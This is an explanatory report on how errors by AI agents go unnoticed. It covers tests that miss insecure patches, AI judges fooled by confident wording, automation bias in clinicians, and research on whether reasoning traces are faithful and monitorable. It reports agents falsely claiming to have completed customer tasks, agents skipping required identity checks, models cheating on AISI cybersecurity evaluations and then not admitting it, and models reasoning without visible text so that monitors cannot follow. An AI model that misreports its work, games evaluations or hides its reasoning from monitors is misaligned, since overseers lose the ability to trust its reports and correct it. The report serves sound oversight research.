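Checking a random sample exposes an error only if the checker notices it. Most organisations rely on software tests, AI judges or human reviewers to recognise errors, and researchers have tested all three on work they knew was wrong.

### Code that passed its tests

Bai and colleagues looked for insecure code that passes functional tests. They gave 150 security-related programming tasks to seven agent frameworks, all using OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, and obtained 1,030 valid runs. They checked whether each patch parsed and passed the functional tests. For security, they checked whether a scan for known weaknesses found a serious one and whether a formula based on risky patterns rated the patch as exploitable. In 252 runs, the patch parsed and passed the functional tests but failed at least one security check. After reading all 252,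 they confirmed 170 silent failures.

In one case, an agent had to repair code that built an operating-system command from user input. It added a length check and renamed some variables but kept the dangerous call. The tests used only harmless inputs, so the patch passed. Agents left out a necessary protection in 82 of the 170 cases, created a new weakness in 52 and wrote an incomplete defence in 36. The incomplete defences had the highest average exploitability score. A reviewer who sees a defence may also assume that the problem has been fixed.

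Several of the frameworks had a second agent that reviewed the code, but in the confirmed cases it rarely flagged the weakness. In a file-reading task, the planning agent never mentioned that users should be able to open files only in one folder. The coding agent followed the plan, and the reviewing agent checked the code against the plan and approved it.

The 170 cases do not give a failure rate for such agents, because Bai and colleagues chose later tasks to fill gaps in their list of failure types and read only the patches that their tools had flagged. GPT-4o-mini is also a small model from 2024. The study does show that passing a functional test is weak evidence that code is secure, since functional tests are not designed to measure security.

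An even weaker software check is whether the run finished without a system error. *MAESTRO* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared three multi-agent system designs on the same question-answering tasks, using six language models. About 75% of the failures were silent, meaning the system returned a plausible-looking answer that was wrong or too incomplete to use. Crashes and timeouts made up 8%. Most of the rest were empty answers, which a person would notice at once. A program that checks only for crashes and timeouts might miss them, and so could miss about 91% of all failures.

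The 75% figure depends partly on which judge sorts the failures. GPT-4o-mini sorted them, and when Ma and colleagues gave other AI judges the same answers, the judges often disagreed about the type of failure. For example, one agent replied that its tools could not determine a politician's country. One judge classified this as an empty answer, which counts as an open failure, and another classified it as a wrong fact, which counts as a silent one.

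### False success

False success is an agent's claim to have finished a task when the system's state shows that it has not. For example, an airline agent may tell a customer that a $686 refund is on its way when the database contains no refund. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied 9,876 runs from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers. The benchmark compares the system's final state with the state a correct run should produce. Advani then sorted the failed runs by what the agent told the customer at the end.

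| | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 1,797 | 4,029 | 4,050 |
| Failed runs | 393 | 895 | 442 |
| False success, as a share of failures | 45% | 47% | 3% |
| Honest failure | 38% | 28% | 79% |
| Unclear | 17% | 24% | 18% |

About one in ten of all airline and retail conversations ended in false success. Advani hypothesizes that false claims were easier to expose in the telecom tasks because the simulated customer could check the state independently. This is only a hypothesis because no other set of tasks had this feature, and the telecom tasks also differed from the others in many other ways.

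The rate of false success also varied widely between agents, making up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures and 79% of those of Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a reasoning model. The Qwen model's reasoning tended to contain arguments that the action should have worked, when checking the database would have shown whether it had.

### Why AI judges missed it

Advani asked five AI judges to read a sample of 295 runs and decide whether the agent had completed the task. AUROC here measures how well a judge's ratings separate false successes from real ones, with 0.5 again meaning chance. The best score across five wordings of the request was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The other four judges were GPT-4o, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, all from 2024 or early 2025, and newer models may do better.

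Advani attributes this to the judges taking confident language as evidence of completion. Three of them rated runs that ended by claiming success as much more complete than runs that ended by admitting failure, regardless of what the agent had done. But removing the closing message raised Claude's AUROC only from 0.58 to 0.64, so the closing words can explain only part of the problem. Giving the judges the full task specification, including the actions the agent should have taken, did not raise the best score. The judges apparently failed to compare what the agent had done with what the task required.

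Judges that look at screenshots make similar mistakes. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes judges that accepted a screen because it resembled the right one, or overlooked a condition such as "cheapest". They also rejected some real successes because the change, such as a deleted database item, did not show on the screen.

Much simpler programs did better than the judges. Advani trained classifiers that count words and two-word phrases and learn which ones are more common in false successes. On tasks absent from their training data, they reached an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85. The classifiers had an advantage because they could learn from thousands of labelled runs how often a word such as "successfully" came with a failure, while the judges had no labelled runs to learn from. Classifiers trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, scored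 only 0.66 to 0.70. Adding 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain brought the simplest classifier back to 0.83.

Advani also reports that, when each method could flag 10% of runs for human review, the classifier found 72% of the false successes and the best judge found 13%. That comparison exaggerates the gap, because the reported figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the runs used to test the classifier but nearly half of those used to test the judge. If 47% of runs are false successes, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of runs can find only 21% of the false successes. AUROC does not depend on the share of false successes, so comparing the classifier's 0.83 with the judge's 0.64 is fairer.

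### Whether the labels were circular

The classifiers might have learned only Advani's labelling rule. Advani labelled the failed runs by searching the closing messages for phrases such as "successfully" and "I cannot", and a classifier that reads the same messages could rely on those phrases.

Several tests count against this. Removing the 30 most informative words and phrases lowered the AUROC by only 0.001. A classifier that never saw the closing message scored 0.924, while one that saw only that message scored 0.934. Human labels agreed with the phrase-based ones in 91.5% of 200 runs. However, the word-removal test was easier to pass because the same tasks could appear in both training and testing. A similar classifier's score fell from 0.94 to 0.83 on new tasks, so part of its success came from recognising the task.

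Advani also tested the classifier on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate personal apps such as email and payments. The label came from a status that the agent wrote to a database, while the classifier saw only the sequence of calls to the apps, so the two had no text in common. Of 1,879 failed runs in which the agent reported a status, 75.8% claimed success. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.95, and the best judge reached 0.54. These results come from older models (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder).

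The AppWorld results are good evidence that false success does not depend on how Advani labelled the customer-service runs. They are weak evidence about the judges, because this part of the study compared false successes with honest failures, so every task had failed. A perfect judge would have rejected them all and scored about 0.5, because it could not have ranked one group above the other. The classifier's score of 0.95 shows that it can tell a false claim of success from an admission of failure, but a company would need it to tell false claims from true ones.

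### Corrupt success

A check of the final state also passes runs that reach the right state by breaking the rules, as when an agent issues a refund that the customer is owed but skips the required identity check. Cao, Driouich and Thomas call this corrupt success. According to Advani, they found violations of procedure in 27% to 78% of the runs that tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, had scored as successful.

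### Reviewers that can run the code

An AI judge may do better if it can test the work as well as read about it. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) gave three current Claude models the tools to do so and had them review 90 agent-written patches for Django, a framework for building websites. All the patches had passed the benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong, mostly because they failed a stricter set of tests.

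| Share of wrong patches accepted | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 47% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 60% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 64% | 51% |

At high effort, Opus rejected only 2 of the 35 correct patches. Shen and colleagues estimate that 16.7% of Django patches that pass the ordinary tests are wrong. If Opus reviewed 1,000 such patches at high effort, it would stop about 91 of the 167 wrong ones, let 76 through and reject 48 correct ones. Of the patches it accepted, 91% would be correct, up from 83% before review.

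These figures may understate how well the reviewers did. Shen and colleagues used tests derived from the official repair, which can require details that the original problem report never mentioned. An AI model compared the reports with the tests and found that the report clearly required the tested behaviour for only 6 of the 55 wrong patches. It found that the report did not require that behaviour for 32 others, so accepting some of those patches may have been reasonable. Without those 32, the benefit of high effort over low was no longer statistically clear for any of the models. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, whose software uses AI reviewers of this kind, though the results are not favourable to the product.

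Asking the same model to review a patch again is unlikely to help much. Opus repeated 20 of its high-effort reviews, 11 of them on wrong patches, and reached the same verdict as in the original review each time.

Reviewers also find errors more reliably when the code itself reveals them. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude found all five textbook bugs in every run, including an off-by-one error in page numbering. For bugs that only someone with knowledge of the business would recognise, detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the bug and the model family. One function used the wrong method to estimate rates between known values, but in all five runs the reviewer criticised an assumption about sorting and declared the code correct. A reviewer would also need knowledge of the business to spot a wrong notice period in an insurer's code.

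### People who receive wrong advice

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the system did not flag. For example, a clerk who reads the insurer's wrong refusal and approves it makes an error of commission, while staff who never open the file because the score was above 90% make an error of omission.

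*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan in summer 2025. Forty-four doctors, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, diagnosed six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o), and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half the doctors received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

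Doctors who saw the unchanged recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who saw the planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the difference on those cases was about 28 points. Some of this difference may come from missing out on correct help, because the comparison group had good AI advice. The trial does not show how the doctors would have done without any AI advice.

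Wrong AI advice appears to be worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation in which incorrect AI recommendations lowered 223 health professionals' accuracy below what they achieved without AI.

Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

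*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites work by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy under either label, so the drop may not depend on the "AI" label.

### Where people did better

A similar tool helped in law. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) studied debt cases in which the defendant never responds and the court must check the creditor's paperwork. Sixty-six law students each reviewed 12 cases against seven legal requirements. The researchers randomly assigned some of them an AI assistant that recommended an answer for each requirement and quoted the passages it relied on. A program had matched each quotation to the original file so students could check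 it quickly.

The students' average accuracy rose from about 88% without the assistant to 94% with it, and they worked 26% faster. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some that unaided students avoided. The assistant alone was right about 93% of the time, so the students were mostly checking correct advice, whereas the doctors received planted errors in half their cases.

The assistant helped students find some kinds of defects more than others. Students with the assistant found 17 of the 18 cases in which the creditor had asked for more than the original complaint allowed, while unaided students found 11. Both groups found 3 of the 6 cases with a gap in the record of who had owned the debt. These counts are too small for firm conclusions about any single requirement.

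Some other studies report much lower rates of automation bias. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 1,592 members of the US public followed incorrect AI advice in 9.0% of trials, and West Point cadets did so in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in a sample, first alone and then with AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, they changed a correct judgment about whether the share was above 25% to a wrong one after incorrect advice. In 29, they corrected a wrong judgment after correct advice. Time pressure did not make changes from correct to wrong more frequent, but it made the resulting estimates worse.

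The pathologists' 7% is a share of all assessments made with AI advice, including those where the advice was right, while the radiologists' figures cover only cases with wrong suggestions. A checker who is shown few errors will have a low rate on the pathologists' measure even if almost every error gets through.

Automation bias also depends on the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found weaker evidence of it when experts did realistic work than when paid online participants judged matters they had no stake in. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report*, 2,784 people checked suggested labels and were less likely to correct a wrong one when the correction took extra work. An insurer's reviewer who can approve a refusal with one click but must write a paragraph to overturn it has the same incentive.

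### What each remedy can catch

The most direct remedy for false success is to check the state of the system. If an assistant tells a customer that it has paid a claim, a program can look for the payment, and the assistant's confident wording won't affect the result. It is harder to check whether the payment was correct. This is possible in a benchmark because its designers wrote down the correct final state for each task, but an insurer would have to decide the claim again.

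A second opinion can catch wrong decisions if it is independent enough. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two doctors diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice for three of the cases contained planted errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, averaged from three models of different families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because they saw both cues together, the trial cannot show how much of the gain came from the second opinions.

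Different frameworks built around the same model may not fail independently. Bai and colleagues found that 107 of the 170 insecure patches came from tasks on which at least three of the seven frameworks had produced the same type of weakness. All seven used GPT-4o-mini and nearly the same task descriptions, and the researchers could not separate the effect of the model from that of the descriptions.

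Asking reviewers to answer before they see the AI's recommendation makes them form their own view. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance. It also notes that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task alone, but can increase it otherwise. The pathologists all answered first and still abandoned 38 correct judgments, but the study had no group that saw the advice from the start, so it cannot show how many more they would have abandoned otherwise. Answering first also takes longer, because the reviewer has to do the whole task again. The law students saved time by checking quotations instead.

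These remedies would catch different errors at the insurer.

| Error | Check of the payment records | Second model with the same search tool | Clerk who decides first, using the current policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant reports a payment it never made | Catches it | Might catch it from the activity log | Misses it unless the clerk also looks for the payment |
| The assistant makes a correct payment but skips a required identity check | Misses it | Might catch it from the activity log | Misses it unless the clerk also reviews the steps |
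| The assistant refuses a valid claim under the old policy | Misses it, since no payment is due under the refusal | Misses it | Catches it |

The clerk catches the wrong refusal because of the current policy, and deciding first only makes the clerk more likely to open that policy.

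## Experiments on whether a reasoning trace shows the real cause

A clerk who finds the wrong refusal will probably look in the reasoning trace to learn why the assistant made it. In the water-damage claim, the reason recorded in the trace is that the limit is 30 days and the customer took 45. Researchers have tested whether the reasons in traces are the real causes of decisions, and whether a reader could find the error even when they are.

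### Four questions about a trace

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, separate four questions that are easy to run together.

| Question | Property | What a "yes" would mean in the water-damage claim |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone see the trace? | Visibility | The insurer has the assistant's reasoning, and not just a summary from the model's provider |
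| Does the trace reflect the computation? | Faithfulness | Comparing 45 days with 30 is what led the model to refuse |
| Can researchers isolate the cause inside the model? | Localizability | Altering one small part of the model's internal activity changes the refusal predictably |
| Can a reader detect the error? | Monitorability | A clerk who reads the trace can tell that the refusal is wrong |

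Monitorability depends on the reader as well as the trace. Li and colleagues count a behaviour as monitorable only if a given kind of reader detects it more accurately than a simple baseline, such as always giving the most common verdict. Much of the research is about detecting misbehaviour such as cheating, but the *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also includes ordinary mistakes among the things that effective monitoring can detect.

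In their first case study, Li and colleagues had the open-weight model DeepSeek-14B look for security flaws in 200 pieces of code. They found a pattern in its internal activity that accompanied the written step of identifying a flaw, then blocked that pattern while the model worked. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 cases when they blocked random patterns. This is modest evidence that the written step was related to the verdict.

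Three OpenAI models then graded the analyses as correct, partly correct or incorrect, using the code, the trace, the final answer and a reference answer. Their majority grade matched the human grade in 42% of the 59 cases, while always answering "correct" would have matched it in 53%. Across DeepSeek-14B and two larger models, the judges marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

In one of those analyses, DeepSeek-14B wrote that null characters hidden in the input would make a program reserve too little memory. (In the C programming language, a null character marks the end of a piece of text.) All three judges accepted this argument, but it is wrong. The function that measures the text and the functions that copy it all stop at the same null character, so the copied text fits in the reserved memory.

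A human expert with the same materials agreed moderately well with the original human grades (a kappa of 0.56), but the judges hardly agreed with either person (about 0.15). The materials were therefore more useful to the expert than to the judges, and more faithful traces would not have fixed the judges' poor agreement. Li and colleagues expect newer models to do better.

### Planting a known cause

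Researchers need to know what caused an answer to tell whether the trace leaves it out, so they introduce a cause themselves. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a cue added, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours an option it didn't choose. If the model switches to that option, the cue probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the trace mentions the cue.

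*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) summarises two discouraging early results. In a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, models justified biased answers without mentioning the bias. In a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, models seldom mentioned the hints they had used. In the 2026 paper's own example, Llama-3.1-8B got an algebra question wrong without a hint. When given a hint pointing to the right option, it wrote a coherent derivation of that option and never mentioned the hint, so a reader could not tell from the text that the model had not worked out the answer.

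The written steps in a reasoning trace can help cause a model's answer even when they don't mention a hint that influenced them. Angdembay and colleagues cite work by Zaman and Srivastava in which unmentioned hints still affected the answer through the trace.

The experiment has become less useful for the strongest models because they tend to ignore the cue. If the cue never changes the answer, there is no known cause for the trace to omit. Mayne, Kang and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 began to ignore the cue reliably and that Anthropic, its developer, stopped using the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

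*Towards Agentic Failure Analysis*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, reports thousands of trials with school-maths problems. The trials measured susceptibility (whether a planted bias made a previously correct answer wrong) and acknowledgment (whether the trace referred to the planted content).

| | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Susceptibility | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Acknowledgment | 13.0% | 75.0% |

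Judged by their answers alone, the two models behaved alike, but Claude's traces were far more likely to show that something odd was in the prompt, which could help an investigator. However, the study scored acknowledgment on every biased trial, and the bias broke only 12 or 13 answers per 1,000. The figures therefore mostly describe cues that didn't break an answer, and they don't establish how often either model failed to acknowledge a cue that did.

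Some of those few switches may also be due to chance, since a model can answer the same question differently on different runs. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released a filter for cases where this noise dominates the estimated effect of a cue.

Cues still change the answers of some smaller models, and Li and colleagues used them in their second case study. They gave DeepSeek-14B 398 questions with and without a false expert endorsement. In 48 cases, the model answered correctly without the endorsement but chose the endorsed wrong option with it. One of these questions was about Pope Urban II's discussion of Jerusalem. The model correctly chose pilgrimage on its own, but switched to trade routes when the prompt attributed that answer to a Stanford professor.

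A GPT-5.4 monitor then sorted 22 cases, half of them switched, without a mistake. However, the monitor had the correct answer, which an insurer's reviewer would not have at the start, and every switched case ended in the endorsed wrong option. A rule that used only the final answer, not the trace, also sorted all 22 cases correctly.

Finding the cause inside the model was much harder. The researchers copied internal activity from the run without the endorsement into the run with it, and measured how far this moved the model back towards the right answer. In seven such tests, they found no site where copying reliably had a larger effect when the model had switched its answer than when it had not. The influence may be spread through the model, or the methods may be too weak to find it. About 73% of the traces mentioned the endorsement, but a mention does not prove that the endorsement acted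 in the way the trace describes.

### Correct answers with invalid traces

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, asked a narrower question that a program can check: when a model's answer is right, do the written steps derive it? They used iGSM, a collection of artificial school-maths problems. The program that generates each problem also records every quantity in it and what that quantity depends on. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so numbers wrap around to 0 after 22.

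In one problem, which uses arithmetic modulo 23, each salt marsh has 21 manatees, and each manatee has 21 salivary glands and 18 ilea (part of the gut). Each manatee therefore has 21 + 18 = 39 organs, which wraps around to 16, and each marsh has 21 × 16 = 336, which wraps around to 14. A model might instead add the number of manatees to the number of ilea. That step makes no sense, but it would still give 16 because the number of manatees is also 21.

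The checking program catches this by requiring each step to use the quantities the problem prescribes, refer only to quantities the trace has already defined, and get the arithmetic right. The last step must define the quantity the question asks for.

Puduppully and colleagues trained a small model with 124 million parameters only on valid traces of problems with up to 15 operations. They then tested it on 4,096 new problems at each length, including lengths that were not in the training data.

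| | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that were correct | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| Correct answers with an invalid trace | 0.5% | 7.5% | 31.6% |
| Share of those traces that failed only when compared with the problem | 95% | 78% | 51% |

Of the 750 invalid traces that accompanied correct answers at 23 operations, 352 did not fit the required format, which a simple program could detect. Another 384 were well formed and had correct arithmetic, so their errors could be found only by comparing them with the problem. In nearly all of these 384, a step used the wrong quantity. They accompanied about 16% of the correct answers.

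The researchers also trained models on damaged traces. In some, they shuffled the words and symbols in the opening sentences and left the rest intact. They replaced others with traces from unrelated problems.

| Traces used in training | Accuracy, up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% |
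| First 30% of sentences shuffled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% |
| From another problem | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% |
| No trace | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% |

None of the models trained on damaged traces wrote a valid trace. The one trained on unrelated traces did slightly worse than the one that wrote nothing, so its traces didn't help. It still answered most of the problems because many were short enough to solve without written working. When the shuffling was light, the trace helped greatly on long problems even though it was never a valid derivation. The intact sentences may explain much of that benefit, since accuracy fell as the shuffled part grew.

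A trace without unnecessary steps is also weak evidence that the model planned its solution. A model trained on traces that computed every quantity in the problem learned to include unnecessary steps, while a model trained on traces without them almost never did so. But when the researchers kept a problem's text and asked about a different quantity, the second model sometimes included steps towards the original quantity. On problems with 20 operations, the share of its correct answers with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%.

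These models are tiny by current standards, and Puduppully and colleagues did not measure faithfulness. A model could reason soundly internally and still write an invalid trace. But the conditions were unusually favourable, because the training traces were perfect and the model had no incentive to hide anything. The gap appeared when the problems were longer than those in training. If larger models behave in the same way, an insurer that checks traces on routine claims will overestimate how reliable they are on unusual ones.

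### Testing the faithfulness tests

Researchers have also tried to score faithfulness without planting a cue. One common method deletes the steps of a trace one at a time. For a trace with *T* steps, the score is

(1/*T*) × Σ |P(answer given the whole trace) − P(answer given the trace without step *i*)|,

where the sum runs over all the steps. A high score means that the answer depends heavily on individual steps, which sounds like a sign of faithfulness.

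Angdembay and colleagues compared this score with human labels of traces as faithful or unfaithful, taken from *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025). The AUROC was 0.349, worse than chance, because traces that people called unfaithful tended to get *higher* scores. A likely reason is that a model that has really solved a problem can reach the answer again when a step is missing, while a model that has built its reasons around an answer may not. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) found a similar reversal between two models, where removing the trace changed the answers less in the model that was more faithful by an independent measure.

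When a score disagrees with a human label, the label could be wrong. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) argues that faithfulness has no agreed standard because nobody can observe the model's underlying reasoning, and that people cannot determine whether a trace is faithful by reading it.

Other researchers have therefore built test cases in which they know whether an explanation is faithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, edited models to produce pairs of explanations, one faithful and one unfaithful. According to Angdembay and colleagues, prominent scores often failed to beat random guessing on this test. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found in 2026 that scores related to the step-deletion method did worse than chance on cases they had constructed. Constructed cases may differ from natural ones, but the scores also failed when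 compared with human labels. An investigator therefore needs to test any single score before relying on it.

The benchmark also shows that wrong answers are the hardest case. People labelled 45% of the traces behind wrong answers as unfaithful, compared with 14% of those behind right answers. Someone investigating a silent failure usually starts with a wrong answer and wants to know whether the trace accurately records the mistake. For wrong answers, none of the automatic scores that Angdembay and colleagues tested was detectably better than chance. An AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, had an AUROC of 0.83 for right answers and 0.68 for wrong ones.

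### What a trace can expose

A trace can be useful to an investigator even if nobody can prove that it is faithful, because it only has to provide something to check. For example, a clerk who spots the assistant's outdated 30-day premise in the trace can rerun the claim with the current clause to see whether the decision changes.

A reader who has the source can find a misreading in the same way. A trace can also show that the model noticed a warning and ignored it, as in the experiments with outdated documents.

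*AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that AISI put five leading models through 475 cybersecurity test runs each, and all five cheated. In some cases, the trace showed the model considering whether an action counted as cheating before taking it. Asking the models afterwards was less reliable, because they identified their own conduct and called it wrong less than half the time.

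Traces should be most informative when a task is too hard to do without written working. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that a transformer can carry out only a limited number of steps in sequence before it writes the next token, so a long chain of reasoning has to pass through the text. Consistent with this, Puduppully and colleagues found that accuracy on problems with 15 operations was 98.8% with a valid trace and 24.7% with none. However, their results with shuffled traces suggest that text a model needs may still be partly unreadable to a person.

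OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* concludes that reading the traces of modern reasoning models can catch misbehaviour far more effectively than watching only their actions and outputs. This finding does not directly apply to honest mistakes, which leave no sign of intent in the trace.

Mayne and colleagues provide evidence from ordinary decisions. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a related case. If a model attributes a prediction of no heart disease to one patient's age, for example, the observer can predict what it will say about a similar patient of a different age. Other models made such predictions for about 7,000 pairs of questions on health, business and ethics, with and without the explanations. The measure was

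(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (100% − accuracy without).

If an explanation raises an observer's accuracy from 70% to 80%, it removes 10 of the 30 percentage points of error, and the score is one third. Explanations helped for all 18 models tested, and the best scores were about one third. Any plausible explanation might help a little, so the researchers also replaced the models' explanations with ones from unrelated models that had given the same answer. These helped less, even when the other model was stronger. The models' own explanations therefore contained some information about their decisions that the other models' explanations did not, although most of the observers' errors remained.

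### What stays out of the trace

Some of the explanations behind those averages had serious omissions. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 explained that it would not take an active step that causes harm. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the genders of the people involved, it chose the active step. Neither explanation mentioned gender, so the influence could be discovered only by changing the input and comparing the answers. An insurer could likewise learn more about a suspected bias by comparing decisions on paired claims that differ in one detail than by reading a single well-argued refusal.

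A reasoning trace can leave out some of the model's reasoning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) uses the term "coverage" for whether the trace contains all the reasoning that the model needed for its output. In the AISI tests, some models wrote almost nothing about the step that the monitor flagged, because the models determine how much reasoning they write for each action. An investigator who finds no sign of doubt in such a trace cannot conclude that the model had none.

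A model also cannot report an error that it has not detected. DeepSeek-14B's argument about null characters may have faithfully described how the model reached its verdict, but it would still have misled anyone who trusted it. Many of the agents in the step-by-step studies likewise never acknowledged their first mistake. A more faithful trace would still contain the same false claims, and the reader would need other knowledge to recognise them.

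In the water-damage claim, even a perfectly faithful trace would show the clerk only that the model used the outdated clause. The clerk would need records from outside the model to find out why the search returned it.

### Reasoning without visible text

Models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. In *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how AISI and others might lose the ability to audit, monitor and investigate AI systems. In its summary of that work, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, AISI judged that existing techniques largely worked well but depended on features likely to erode, including reasoning in readable text. The experts disagreed about whether models that reason entirely in their internal state will replace today's designs.

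By December, AISI had found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*). One test used maths problems that models had to solve without writing any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Models that AISI had tested earlier could only solve problems that would take such a student up to about six minutes.

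OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links pretraining to how well models can reason without writing out their steps. Models whose base versions predicted text better were also better at this, and some design changes also improved it. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* describes a recent change that lets OpenAI's models think for longer before they write each token, which may make their reasoning less transparent. Models can also influence what their traces show, and OpenAI found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can strengthen this ability. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their traces as they grow more capable.

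AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for behaviour that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. But many serious mistakes require very little reasoning. Comparing 45 days with 30 is far easier than solving a six-minute competition problem, so an assistant could refuse the water-damage claim without writing any reasoning.

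## What investigators can recover from logs

The clerk who opens the water-damage file seven months later may therefore find little or no reasoning in it. The clerk may still be able to explain the refusal, depending on what the insurer saved on the day of the decision.

### One refusal, four records

If the insurer saved only the answer, the file contains the customer's report and the words "Declined, late notification". A clerk who knows the current policy can see that the refusal was wrong, since 45 days is within the 60-day limit. But the clerk can't tell from the file whether the assistant read an old policy, misread the current one or miscounted the days, and each fault needs a different repair.

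The reasoning trace also shows the clerk that the written argument relies on a 30-day limit and correctly compares it with 45 days. Traces can leave out the real cause of an answer, so the limit is only a lead to check. The clerk still doesn't know where the limit came from. The assistant could have retrieved it, misread it or recalled it from training.

From a full activity log, the clerk can see the search query, the old wording that came back, and whether the new wording was anywhere in the results. The log also shows the 96% score and the 90% threshold, but no sign of a reviewer. Since it lists every step as successful, the clerk has to compare the document with a register of current policies to recognise the error. To learn why the old policy was still searchable, the clerk would need a history of changes to the document collection.

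The log becomes more useful if each decision has an identifier that later systems copy. The clerk can then trace how the refusal led to the higher premium and the second assistant's demand for extra proof, and can look for other customers affected by the same document. At the earlier rate of 2,000 decisions a day, 20 of them silently wrong, seven months would produce about 420,000 decisions and 4,200 errors. A program could pick out the refusals that relied on the old policy and involved a delay of 31 to 60 days, so staff would not have to reopen every case. Outcomes alone would be a poor guide, because a customer who accepts a wrong refusal leaves the same record as one who accepts a correct refusal.

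### What to save at the time

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes a framework for such investigations that sorts causes into system factors (such as training and the code around the model), contextual factors (the task, tools and information the agent had) and cognitive errors (such as overlooking or misunderstanding an input). In the water-damage claim, the outdated document is a contextual factor and search code that ignores dates is a system factor, so an investigator who looked only for a cognitive error might find nothing wrong.

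To tell these causes apart, investigators need activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools, including the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it. Ezell and colleagues recommend that incident reports include the less sensitive material and that companies keep the rest for investigators who request it. For the insurer, the most useful items would be these:

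| What to save | What it would help the clerk find out |
|---|---|
| The search query, and the text and version of each document returned | Whether the new policy was among the results |
| The exact versions and settings of the model, its instructions and the surrounding code | Whether an update came just before the error |
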